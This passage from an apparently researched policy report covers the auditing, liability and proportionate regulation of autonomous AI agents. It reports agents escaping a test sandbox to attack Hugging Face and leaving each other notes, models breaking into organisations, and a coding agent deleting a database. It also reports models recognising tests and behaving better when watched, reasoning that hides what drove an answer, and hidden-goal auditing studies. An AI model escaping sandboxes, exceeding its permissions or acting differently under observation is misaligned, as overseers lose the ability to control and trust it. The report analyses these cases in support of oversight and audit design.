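| 4 | Approver, who authorises actions that AI has prepared | Yes, but oversight becomes more difficult |
| 5 | Observer, who monitors AI as it acts within set limits | Under strain, because firms will struggle to show meaningful human control |

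At level 5, the bank still has a named manager responsible for lending, but she may be unable to show what control she had. Firms told Mills they wanted clearer guidance on the "reasonable steps" such a manager must take. He also sees problems with meeting the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A customer who agrees once to let an agent manage her savings may not understand the thousands of small decisions that follow, and may lose money before she notices.

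Mills concludes that the FCA should adapt its rules instead of replacing them. He expects the rules to need changes as systems move beyond level 4, and doubts that full autonomy would fit the current rules or be acceptable to the British public. The FCA's board and executives will decide whether to adopt his recommendations.

The table may make level 4 look safer than it is. An employee who approves 2,000 loans a day is formally an approver, but evidence on automation bias suggests she will mostly agree with the agent. She may have less influence than an observer who has time to investigate unusual results and can switch the agent off. A regulator that checked only whether a human had authorised each action would reward a kind of review that works badly.

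Mills also thinks the FCA needs its own AI tools to monitor the market. Banks that use similar models may all refuse the same type of customer or sell the same investment at once, and no bank can see this from its own records. UK law already allows the Treasury to designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, which the FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority then oversee jointly. According to Reed and colleagues, a designated AI company would have to assess itself annually and test how it would cope with serious disruption. That should make an outage less damaging, but it would do little to help anyone understand the bank's agent.

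International regulators have been more cautious. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published supervisory tools for AI on 25 May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) notes that the tools cover agentic AI and the whole life of a system, but are neither binding nor prescriptive. Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk* quotes a passage that lists "autonomy and control issues" among the risks that may emerge. IOSCO then ran a survey until 26 June on how firms handle governance, disclosure and record keeping, according to Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

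### Whether compliance protects a firm

Regulators usually treat firms that follow the rules more leniently. Under the AI Act, a developer's system is presumed to comply if the developer follows the official European standards. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act goes further, giving a defence to certain firms that substantially follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks. But compliance doesn't guarantee that a firm can keep using its system, because Article 82 of the AI Act lets authorities demand changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement and still proves dangerous.

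Compliance gives much less protection against people who sue. US courts generally treat safety regulations as a minimum, so a company can obey them all and still be negligent or sell a defective product. English courts take a similar approach. In *Barr v Biffa* (2012), people living near a landfill sued over the smell, and the Court of Appeal held that the operator couldn't defeat their claim merely by complying with its waste permit. By the same reasoning, the bank couldn't defeat a negligence claim merely by showing that it had appointed a trained overseer.

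There are exceptions. A Texas statute presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if it complied with a mandatory federal safety standard that governed the risk, though the claimant can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate. Federal approval can even block a claim completely. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court rejected a patient's state-law claims over a burst heart catheter because federal regulators had approved the device after a detailed safety review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a claim over a drug's warning label even though the same regulators had approved the label. The rulings differed mainly because the statutes were worded differently, so an AI developer's protection would depend on what Congress wrote into any approval scheme.

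Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, breaking a safety rule can lead to a presumption of defect, but a developer that follows the rules gets no equivalent presumption in its favour. It has a complete defence only if the legal requirements caused the defect. The AI Act leaves developers so much choice about how to provide oversight that they will rarely be able to say the law made them build a dangerous agent.

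Compliance can also produce evidence against a firm. Reed and colleagues warn that other regulators can use what a firm finds while monitoring for one of them, so bias discovered under an FCA requirement could also reveal breaches of the AI Act and the GDPR. Rejected applicants could use the same evidence. If the bank's monitoring revealed discrimination in March and the bank kept the agent running until June, its reports would show how long it had known.

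## Whether such systems can be audited

A bank that reports on its own loan agent may leave out anything embarrassing. When Ofcom reviewed the first risk assessments that online platforms had written about themselves, it found that many platforms had omitted important information about governance or had not made clear who was responsible for the assessment, according to Reed and colleagues. In an audit, an independent examiner does the checking. A system is auditable if that examiner can establish what it did, why it did it, and whether it met a stated standard.

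Auditing a charity's accounts is a familiar job, and it needs five things:

- A standard. Accounting rules settle what counts as income.
- Reliable evidence. The auditor can compare the charity's books with its bank statements.
- A competent examiner. The auditor knows how charities hide losses.
- Independence. The treasurer isn't the auditor's brother-in-law.
- Representative behaviour. The charity keeps its books the same way in the months that the auditor doesn't check.

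People who test AI models worry a great deal that a model will behave differently when it is being audited. Accountants seldom have this problem, because a receipt doesn't change when an auditor arrives.

### Choosing a standard

Checking whether a company followed a procedure is much easier than checking whether its model is safe. For example, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A bank that uses an AI agent to decide on loans can pass an audit against this standard by showing that its staff assess the agent's risks and record what they find, even if the agent turns down good applicants.

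An auditor could test for that directly, because banks have long measured who gets loans and who repays them. No comparable measure exists for an agent's tendency to break out of a test network. Even one escape seems too many, but no developer can promise that there will be none. Without an agreed standard, an auditor often has to judge a developer against the developer's own promises.

### What a system did and why

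Reed and colleagues quote the Mills Review's view that regulators and customers should be able to find out what an agent has done, who authorised it and how it turned out. Even if no one understands the model, a firm can keep records of all this, including each command an agent ran, each file it opened and the permissions it had at the time. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months.

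Records can still disappear. When OpenAI's staff rebuilt the compromised package service in July, they also wiped the agents' first message board. An outside auditor also needs a right to see the records. UK financial firms that outsource important work must ensure that the supplier gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to relevant data and premises. Reed and colleagues say this rule led technology suppliers to offer financial firms special contract terms, but expect suppliers of AI agents to resist making promises about how the agents will behave.

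It is hard to establish why an agent did something. A model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, can omit what caused its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. In the other cases, an auditor who relied on the written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence.

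That result comes from old models and artificial questions, and written reasoning can be useful evidence even when it leaves things out. An auditor can compare an agent's reasoning with the commands it then ran, and METR's investigators learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face breach from such reasoning. But auditors may not always be able to rely on this evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

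How much an audit needs to show depends on the legal question. If an agent switched off a carbon monoxide alarm, the log may be enough for the injured family to show a malfunction. A court deciding whether to treat the act as deliberate needs more information, as does an engineer trying to prevent it from happening again. Reed and colleagues point out that a model's response to a situation may be impossible to reproduce, so even a well-documented failure may be little help in predicting whether the system will fail again.

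### When disclosure is not enough

Legislators often respond to secrecy by making companies disclose more. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure works for some kinds of opacity and fails for others. It compares six ways of governing technology, from the rules on sentencing software in American courts to AI developers' voluntary commitments, and finds a different kind of opacity in each.

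| Kind of opacity | Why outsiders can't see | Rost's example | Does disclosure help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company keeps information secret | Sentencing software | Yes |
| Complexity | There is too much to review | More than 1,250 authorised AI medical devices in the US | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn words such as "fairness" into technical specifications | The EU AI Act | Partly |
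| Epistemic | Nobody has a way to measure what matters | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | No |
| Adversarial | The system detects an examination and responds to it | The UK AI Security Institute's tests | No |
| Self-referential | The company sets the standard, tests itself and interprets the results | Developers' voluntary commitments | No |

The simplest case is COMPAS, a program American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker treated the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the program but required written warnings about its limits. Researchers later found that it predicted reoffending only slightly better than untrained volunteers. Anyone with statistical training could have audited COMPAS if its maker had been required to disclose the method.

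Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without having to be cleverer than the people who built the plant. An AI model has no comparable physical parts to count or measure. Rost stresses that a test can show that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one.

He is less convincing when he links the kinds of opacity to a system's capability. The most capable systems in his sample are also governed by the weakest institutions, and he acknowledges that he can't separate the two explanations. He made all the ratings himself and offers the patterns as hypotheses. Self-referential opacity has little to do with capability, since a law that brought in an outside examiner would remove much of it. Ordinary secrecy also persists among frontier developers. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and kept the right to redact METR's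 findings, and a law could take both powers away.

Whether an audit succeeds can depend on how much of the system the auditor can see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic had planted something for the teams to find. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and so can't tell when to stop looking.

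An auditor who can't explain a model can still do part of an audit. Rost notes that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system's internal workings. Similarly, an auditor can check that the off switch works, that a loan agent can't exceed its spending cap, and that someone is monitoring the alarms.

### Who chooses and pays the examiner

Ramakrishnan thinks many outside experts who used to work for the large developers probably still own shares or options in them. They also have friends there. Even an expert with no such ties may hesitate to publish a damaging report if the developer can refuse access next time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also depends on developers' cooperation because it can't compel them to hand over a model. Rost points out that nobody has to tell Parliament when a developer refuses.

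There is good evidence from another industry that how auditors are hired affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

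Auditing an AI system takes more judgement than measuring smoke, so a lenient auditor would be harder to catch. The choice of auditor therefore matters more, but assigning auditors at random would be difficult while so few firms have the necessary skills.

### A model that recognises the test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run cleanly until it ended. The cars passed but emitted far more on the road. The auditors had a clear standard and took accurate measurements with good instruments, but the cars ran cleanly only in the laboratory.

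AI models can do something similar without anyone having programmed it. In a 2025 study of covert rule-breaking, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that models increasingly recognised when they were being tested. This affected the results, because models misbehaved less when they believed they were in a test. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised evaluations with close to 80% accuracy, although he did not test this himself.

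Good behaviour in a test has become weaker evidence in a model's favour, though bad behaviour is still strong evidence against it. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and an auditor can likewise examine records of how people use a model. This works for common faults such as bad medical advice, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model would ever attack a power grid.

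Rare failures are hard to rule out even if the model behaves the same way everywhere. If an auditor runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failures, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000:

3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

A company that then gave the agent a million tasks could still see 3,000 failures. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure, all representative of real use.

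Measuring what a model can do has also become harder. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours) and considered none of them robust.

Estimates of a model's time horizon depend on how the examiner scores doubtful runs, such as those in which the model gets the right answer by exploiting a flaw in the task. Counting these runs as failures lowers the estimate, counting them as successes raises it, and leaving them out gives a figure in between. A law that applied to models with a time horizon above 50 hours would cover GPT-5.6 Sol if the runs were counted as successes or left out, but exempt it if they were counted as failures. Measuring long time horizons also requires long tasks, and METR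 said in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

### Audit laws and pledges in the United States

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares these audits to those the EU already requires of large online platforms. The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", defined as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

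A company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have expertise in the safety of frontier models. According to Wilson Sonsini, the company must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its public documents, but can impose security and confidentiality rules.

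The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each company to write, publish and follow a safety framework. An auditor reports on whether the company has substantially done so, but doesn't certify that a model is safe. Under the engrossed text (the version before final passage), the framework must explain how the company manages risks from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI's framework had promised to monitor every test of hacking agents, an auditor would have reported that the company broke the promise. The auditor would have had much less to report if the framework had promised only "appropriate" monitoring.

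The same text bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. These rules are sensible, but the company still chooses its auditor and can hire a more agreeable one the following year. The penalty also isn't large for companies of this size. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts it at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so victims can't sue under it.

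California enacted two laws on AI audits in September 2026. SB 813 relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state approves to check developers' safety measures. Senator Jerry McNerney drafted it as a voluntary scheme for developers. AB 1405 regulates the auditors by having them enrol with a state agency and giving people a way to report their misconduct. It covers who may audit but does not define what counts as a safe model.

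At the federal level, auditing depends only on promises by companies. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

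| Measure | Who examines | Against what | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor that the developer hires | The Act and the developer's own safety framework | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later |
| California SB 813 | Private bodies that the state approves | In McNerney's draft, a risk-reduction plan that the state has approved | 1 January 2027 at the earliest |
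| California AB 1405 | Auditors who enrol with the state | Rules for auditors, with no safety standard for models | 1 January 2027 at the earliest |
| White House accord | External auditor | Internal controls, with no statutory standard | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Outside evaluators inside the company | No statutory standard | Announced in September 2026 |

Evaluators who work inside a developer's offices every day could see more than an auditor who visits once a year. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent monitoring doesn't equip regulators to oversee agents or intervene in their actions. An audit report written in March is also of little use for a model that appears in June. An evaluator at OpenAI in May might have asked why agents were leaving each other notes. But embedded evaluators may come to share the staff's point of view, and a developer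 that let them in voluntarily can ask them to leave.

### The incentive not to look

All these measures depend on someone inside the company having looked for problems and recorded what they found. As Ramakrishnan argues, the prospect of lawsuits discourages this, because test results can help a victim prove causation. They can also show that the developer knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Regulation has a similar effect. Reed and colleagues write that firms will prefer not to know about a danger when they would learn of it too late to prevent the harm but early enough to be held responsible.

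Suppose a developer suspects that its chatbot has been worsening users' eating disorders. A proper study would cost $1 million. If it confirmed the suspicion, the developer could fix the model and avoid $10 million in future damages, but the study would also add $15 million to what it expects to pay for past harm. The developer would be $6 million worse off for having looked:

$10 million − $15 million − $1 million = −$6 million

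Makers of drugs and cars face similar temptations, but regulators can order them to test their products and report dangers. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because regulation is weaker and because society depends on the developers themselves to discover the risks. He suggests that legislatures could change the calculation in several ways:

- A developer that loses a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm.
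- It would also pay extra if it hadn't hired competent, independent investigators to look for risks of that kind.
- After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had failed to hire such investigators would be personally liable.

In the chatbot example, extra damages with an expected cost of more than $6 million would make the study worth doing. But these penalties apply only after somebody has sued and won. A developer would pay nothing if its victims never connected their injuries to its model. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed the break-ins. Ramakrishnan doubts that the penalties would be enough. He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate, and give government officials or independent firms the power to check that they do.

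Mandatory reporting addresses part of the problem if the definition of an incident is broad enough. Illinois's engrossed text gives a developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The enacted version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach involved none of these harms, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if a model had used deception against OpenAI to defeat its controls, and only if this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly have argued that finding a hole in a sandbox isn't deception.

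Legislators can also make it safer for people to disclose information. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. A separate federal board investigates plane crashes, and claimants can't use its conclusions about the cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though they can use its factual findings.

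The Illinois Act protects employees who raise concerns, and its engrossed text exempts incident reports from freedom-of-information requests. The exemption keeps the reports from journalists but doesn't by itself stop a claimant from demanding the same facts in a lawsuit, so a developer worried about damages would still have a reason not to look for problems. Shielding everything from lawsuits would go too far, because victims often have no other source of evidence. The aviation rule seems a better compromise, since it shields the investigators' opinions and leaves the facts available.

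Anthropic searched for its own breaches and disclosed them, which suggests that the incentive is easy to overstate. A company may value its reputation for candour more than it fears a lawsuit. But Anthropic searched only after OpenAI's admission had made the question unavoidable, and its breaches had caused modest harm. Ramakrishnan worries more about a developer that learns it has caused harm it could never pay for. Such a company has little left to lose, so it might take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

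### Using AI to audit AI

No team of people can read millions of pages of transcripts, and Reed and colleagues conclude that real-time oversight of agents is possible only with automation. AI auditors can read everything, but even a good one produces many false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose an AI auditor reads a million transcripts, of which 100 contain serious misconduct. It catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

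| | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misconduct | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged transcripts would contain misconduct. People would still have to read about 10,000 of them, which a team could manage, though it could not manage a million.

The ten cases that the auditor missed are more worrying. If a second auditor also missed 10%, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, together they would miss only one case in a hundred. But two copies of the same model may miss the same ten. METR's investigators had this problem, since their AI readers ran on one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. An auditor's model should preferably come from a different developer, but models trained on similar data may still miss the same cases.

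An automated auditor also has to be audited. Examiners can do this without understanding how it works, by mixing transcripts of known misconduct with real ones and counting how many of the planted transcripts it finds. This measures how well it detects the kinds of misconduct the examiners thought to plant, but gives no assurance that it would detect new kinds.

Finding the cause of a problem is harder than flagging it. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic had AI agents attempt the same hidden-goal exercise it had given to the human teams. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Today's models would probably be better at finding hidden goals, but also at hiding them. AI auditors are already useful for deciding what human auditors should read, but it would be premature to let them sign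 off on an audit.

### Before release and after an incident

Investigations after an incident have so far revealed more than tests before release. METR's investigators reconstructed most of the Hugging Face breach in six days at OpenAI. They knew that something had gone wrong and roughly when. Investigators also read records of what the model did when it had real targets, whereas an examiner before release has to imagine every way a model might fail and test for each, and the model may recognise the test.

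The investigation succeeded in large part because the agents had left a message board and readable reasoning, the company they attacked noticed, and OpenAI agreed to let investigators in. Investigators cannot examine an incident that nobody detects, and if models' written reasoning becomes less informative, they may establish what happened but remain unsure why.

Audits before a test or release can do more if they examine the people and equipment around a model as well as the model itself. In June 2026, an outside auditor at OpenAI would have needed only to ask whether the monitoring software was running on the hacking tests, whether the sandbox shared a service with internet access, and who had the authority to stop a test when an alarm went off. The auditor would not have needed to predict that agents would attack Hugging Face. The answers were available and did not depend on how the model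 behaved when it was being watched. The auditor still could not have guaranteed that the sandbox would hold, because some of its flaws were unknown. Some writers would therefore require developers of systems that could do irreversible harm to prove that running them is safe before doing so.

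## Fitting legal burdens to risks nobody can measure

A duty to prove that a system is safe before running it could keep a developer from selling it for years. Whether that burden is justified depends on proportionality, the principle that a legal burden or penalty must fit the size of the risk or wrong. Judges and legislators use this principle to limit what the state may impose, to decide how much to demand of each regulated entity, and to set penalties. Each use requires an estimate of how likely or serious a harm is, and for unpredictable AI systems those estimates may be little better than guesses.

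### Limits, duties and penalties

In EU law, a public measure must be suitable for its aim, necessary (no milder measure would work as well) and not excessive. The Court of Justice applied these tests in *Fedesa* (1990), when the animal medicine industry challenged a ban on giving hormones to livestock. The court upheld the ban and said it would strike down such a measure only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate".

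Suppose the EU required developers to test hacking agents only on computers with no internet connection, which would cost each developer €30 million a year. The rule is clearly suitable, because an agent with no connection is unlikely to reach anyone. But a developer could argue that compulsory monitoring would work as well for €2 million, or that €30 million is excessive for so small a risk. A judge can't assess either argument without some idea of how often monitored agents escape and what they do next.

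Legislators also grade duties by risk, so a corner shop that sells a few fireworks has lighter duties than the factory that makes them. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A regulator who doesn't know the probability can't calculate the risk, even if she understands the severity.

Penalties have to fit the wrong. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in undeclared cash, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Supreme Court held that this would be an unconstitutionally excessive fine, partly because his failure to report the money had done very little harm. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbids penalties disproportionate to the offence.

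### More oversight for systems that are harder to oversee

The AI Act's preamble calls for rules that match the "intensity and scope of the risks" (European Commission, *Recital 26*). Ebers (2024) argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Act doesn't follow this approach consistently. But the Act follows it closely for human oversight of high-risk systems, requiring measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

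Increasing oversight as risk increases works for most machines. A site manager who hires a bigger crane can put a second person on the ground to watch the load. An AI agent with more autonomy also needs more oversight, but its autonomy makes it harder to oversee.

Suppose a bank employee needs ten minutes to check a loan decision properly. One employee can check all the decisions of a system that makes 40 a day, but if an agent makes 4,000, the bank needs 84 employees working eight-hour days. Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm each match made by some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits. Applying that rule to the loan agent would take 167 employees. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight can cost so much that it defeats the purpose of using an agent. Adding employees may also do little to improve oversight if nobody can follow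 the agent's reasons.

The article requires developers to build oversight measures into a system only "when technically feasible". When this is not feasible, they must still find measures that the deployer can carry out, so the condition gives them less relief than it seems to.

Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* compares the Act with the British safety standard "as low as reasonably practicable". The standard draws heavily on *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner died when an unsupported part of a tunnel collapsed. Under it, an employer has to keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth.

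Teichmann thinks a developer shouldn't release a high-risk system if the best available measures still leave an unacceptable risk. But he also suggests that where nobody knows how to remove a risk, the developer might argue that it has done everything practicable and that the remaining risk is acceptable for now. Both statements could apply to an agent that sometimes looks for ways around its limits. The stricter one fits the Act better, since Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable even if no developer could have reduced it further, though someone still has to judge how much risk remains.

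A minimum duty for every AI system would avoid part of this problem. Shankar S, a governance adviser, argues in *Response to Consultation* that proportionality "presupposes a floor". He sent the submission in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. He would let firms rely on an AI system only if people can observe, challenge and interrupt it without depending on its assessment of itself. A loan agent that asks for human help only when its confidence is low would fail this test, because it wouldn't ask when it was confident but wrong. A regulator can check whether a system passes without estimating any risk. But a minimum duty doesn't settle how much more the law should require of a dangerous system.

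### Substitutes for risk

Legislators who can't measure a risk often regulate a measurable proxy for it. For the most capable AI models, they usually choose training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model.

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent (European Commission, *Article 51*). The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. The European Commission explains that this threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which cost tens of millions to train. Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take steps to keep them safe, even if they release them as open source, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

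California and Illinois set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls below that threshold but counts as especially risky under EU law.

Compute also becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves each year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in three years, below the EU's threshold. The Commission can change the threshold and designate models below it. It acknowledges that smaller models may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or through "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools (European Commission).

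The threshold can also catch harmless models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities don't create one. This may be very hard, since tests can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and whoever has to prove something about a risk nobody can measure will usually lose.

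Even a perfect measure of training compute would miss much of what went wrong in the Hugging Face breach. The amount of compute used to train OpenAI's models was the same whether their filters were on or off, and whether or not the sandbox had a route to the internet.

Revenue is easier to check, and California and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The threshold protects small firms from costs they can't afford, which is a legitimate part of proportionality, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a firm's model is. A company with revenue of $400 million could train a model as capable as a larger firm's and avoid Illinois's audits. It would also have less to lose in a lawsuit, so a revenue threshold can exempt the firms that liability deters least.

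The AI Act's list of high-risk uses classifies systems by the area in which people use them. A program that marks school tests may count as high-risk because education is on the list, but a coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database generally won't, because writing software isn't listed. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Legislators hadn't yet settled the final text, so the proportion may now be lower. But some cases remain unclear, such as whether an agent that trains a company's staff counts as part of an "educational or vocational training institution".

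Capability thresholds come closest to the risk itself. A law could apply to any model that can break into a well-defended network without help. But test results can depend heavily on the scoring, as METR's widely differing estimates for a single model show, and a model may perform below its ability when it detects a test. Less capable models can also cause harm, for example by rejecting women in recruitment. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which may leave out discrimination by weaker ones.

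Reed and colleagues make a similar complaint about the Act as a whole, that fixed procedures can be too strict for some uses and miss dangers nobody anticipated in 2024. They say designing safeguards against an unknown risk in an unknown setting is largely "informed guesswork", and suggest that regulators may have to let each firm devise its own. That would use the firm's knowledge of its system, but the firm would also have a reason to understate the danger.

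These errors matter less when the duty is light. A developer loses a few days' work if it is wrongly required to notify a regulator, but it may lose its business if it is wrongly required to withdraw its model. Rough thresholds are therefore easier to justify for notification and record keeping than for bans. Regulators can also use them to decide which models to examine more closely before imposing heavier duties.

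### What a fine can do

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. The maximum, set out on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €50 billion:

3% × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists higher maximums of 7% of turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices such as social scoring. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, that would be €3.5 billion. A developer with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined €15 million, three-quarters of its turnover, for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission must take proportionality into account, so it would probably impose much less.

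The €1.5 billion maximum looks very different against harms of different sizes:

| Harm from the breach | Maximum fine compared with the harm |
|---|---|
| €10 million | 150 times the harm |
| €1.5 billion | Equal to it |
| €100 billion | 1.5% of it |
| €1 trillion | 0.15% of it |

When setting a fine under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, not just the damage. A fine of 150 times the harm seems excessive if the breach could never have done anything worse, but a large fine might be proportionate if the developer ran a real risk of catastrophe and was lucky. The Commission would then have to estimate the harm from a disaster that didn't happen, much as a jury would in awarding punitive damages for a near miss.

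For the largest harms, the fine is too small to deter on its own. Suppose a safeguard costs €200 million a year, and a developer that skips it has a 10% chance of getting caught and paying the maximum:

10% × €1.5 billion = €150 million

The developer saves €50 million a year, on average, by breaking the law. Unlike a huge damages award, the fine won't bankrupt a developer of this size, but the developer can therefore treat it as a cost of doing business.

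The Commission can fine a developer only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so one that took every reasonable precaution with an unpredictable model would have a defence. The Commission can still ask that developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine it for refusing. This second power is probably more useful than the first for a system that nobody fully understands, because the Commission can make the request without showing that anyone was careless.

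### Acting before the odds are known

People who agree about how bad a disaster would be may still disagree completely about its probability. Economists and policy analysts call this disagreement "deep uncertainty" when there is no accepted way to settle it. Lawyers have argued about a similar problem for decades in cases on food, chemicals and the environment.

One side relies on the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a 1996 ban on British beef exports, imposed over fears that mad cow disease could infect people. The court held that EU institutions may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk become fully apparent. The argument is strongest for AI systems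 that could do irreversible harm, because conclusive evidence might come only after the harm is done.

Supporters of precaution often want the developer to prove that its system is safe. The developer knows most about the system, profits from it, and will have little reason to pay for research if ignorance counts in its favour. Since 1962, drug makers have had to show US regulators that a new drug is safe and effective, and get their approval, before selling it in the US. British safety law also puts some of the burden of proof on employers. An employer prosecuted for failing to do what was reasonably practicable has to prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more.

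Sceptics reply that a risk nobody has measured can't justify a heavy burden. In the *Benzene* case (1980), the US Supreme Court struck down a government agency's decision to cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes cancer, in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. The leading opinion said the agency first had to show that the existing level posed a significant risk. It said a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance from breathing petrol fumes might be. Informed people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe may differ by more than those two figures do.

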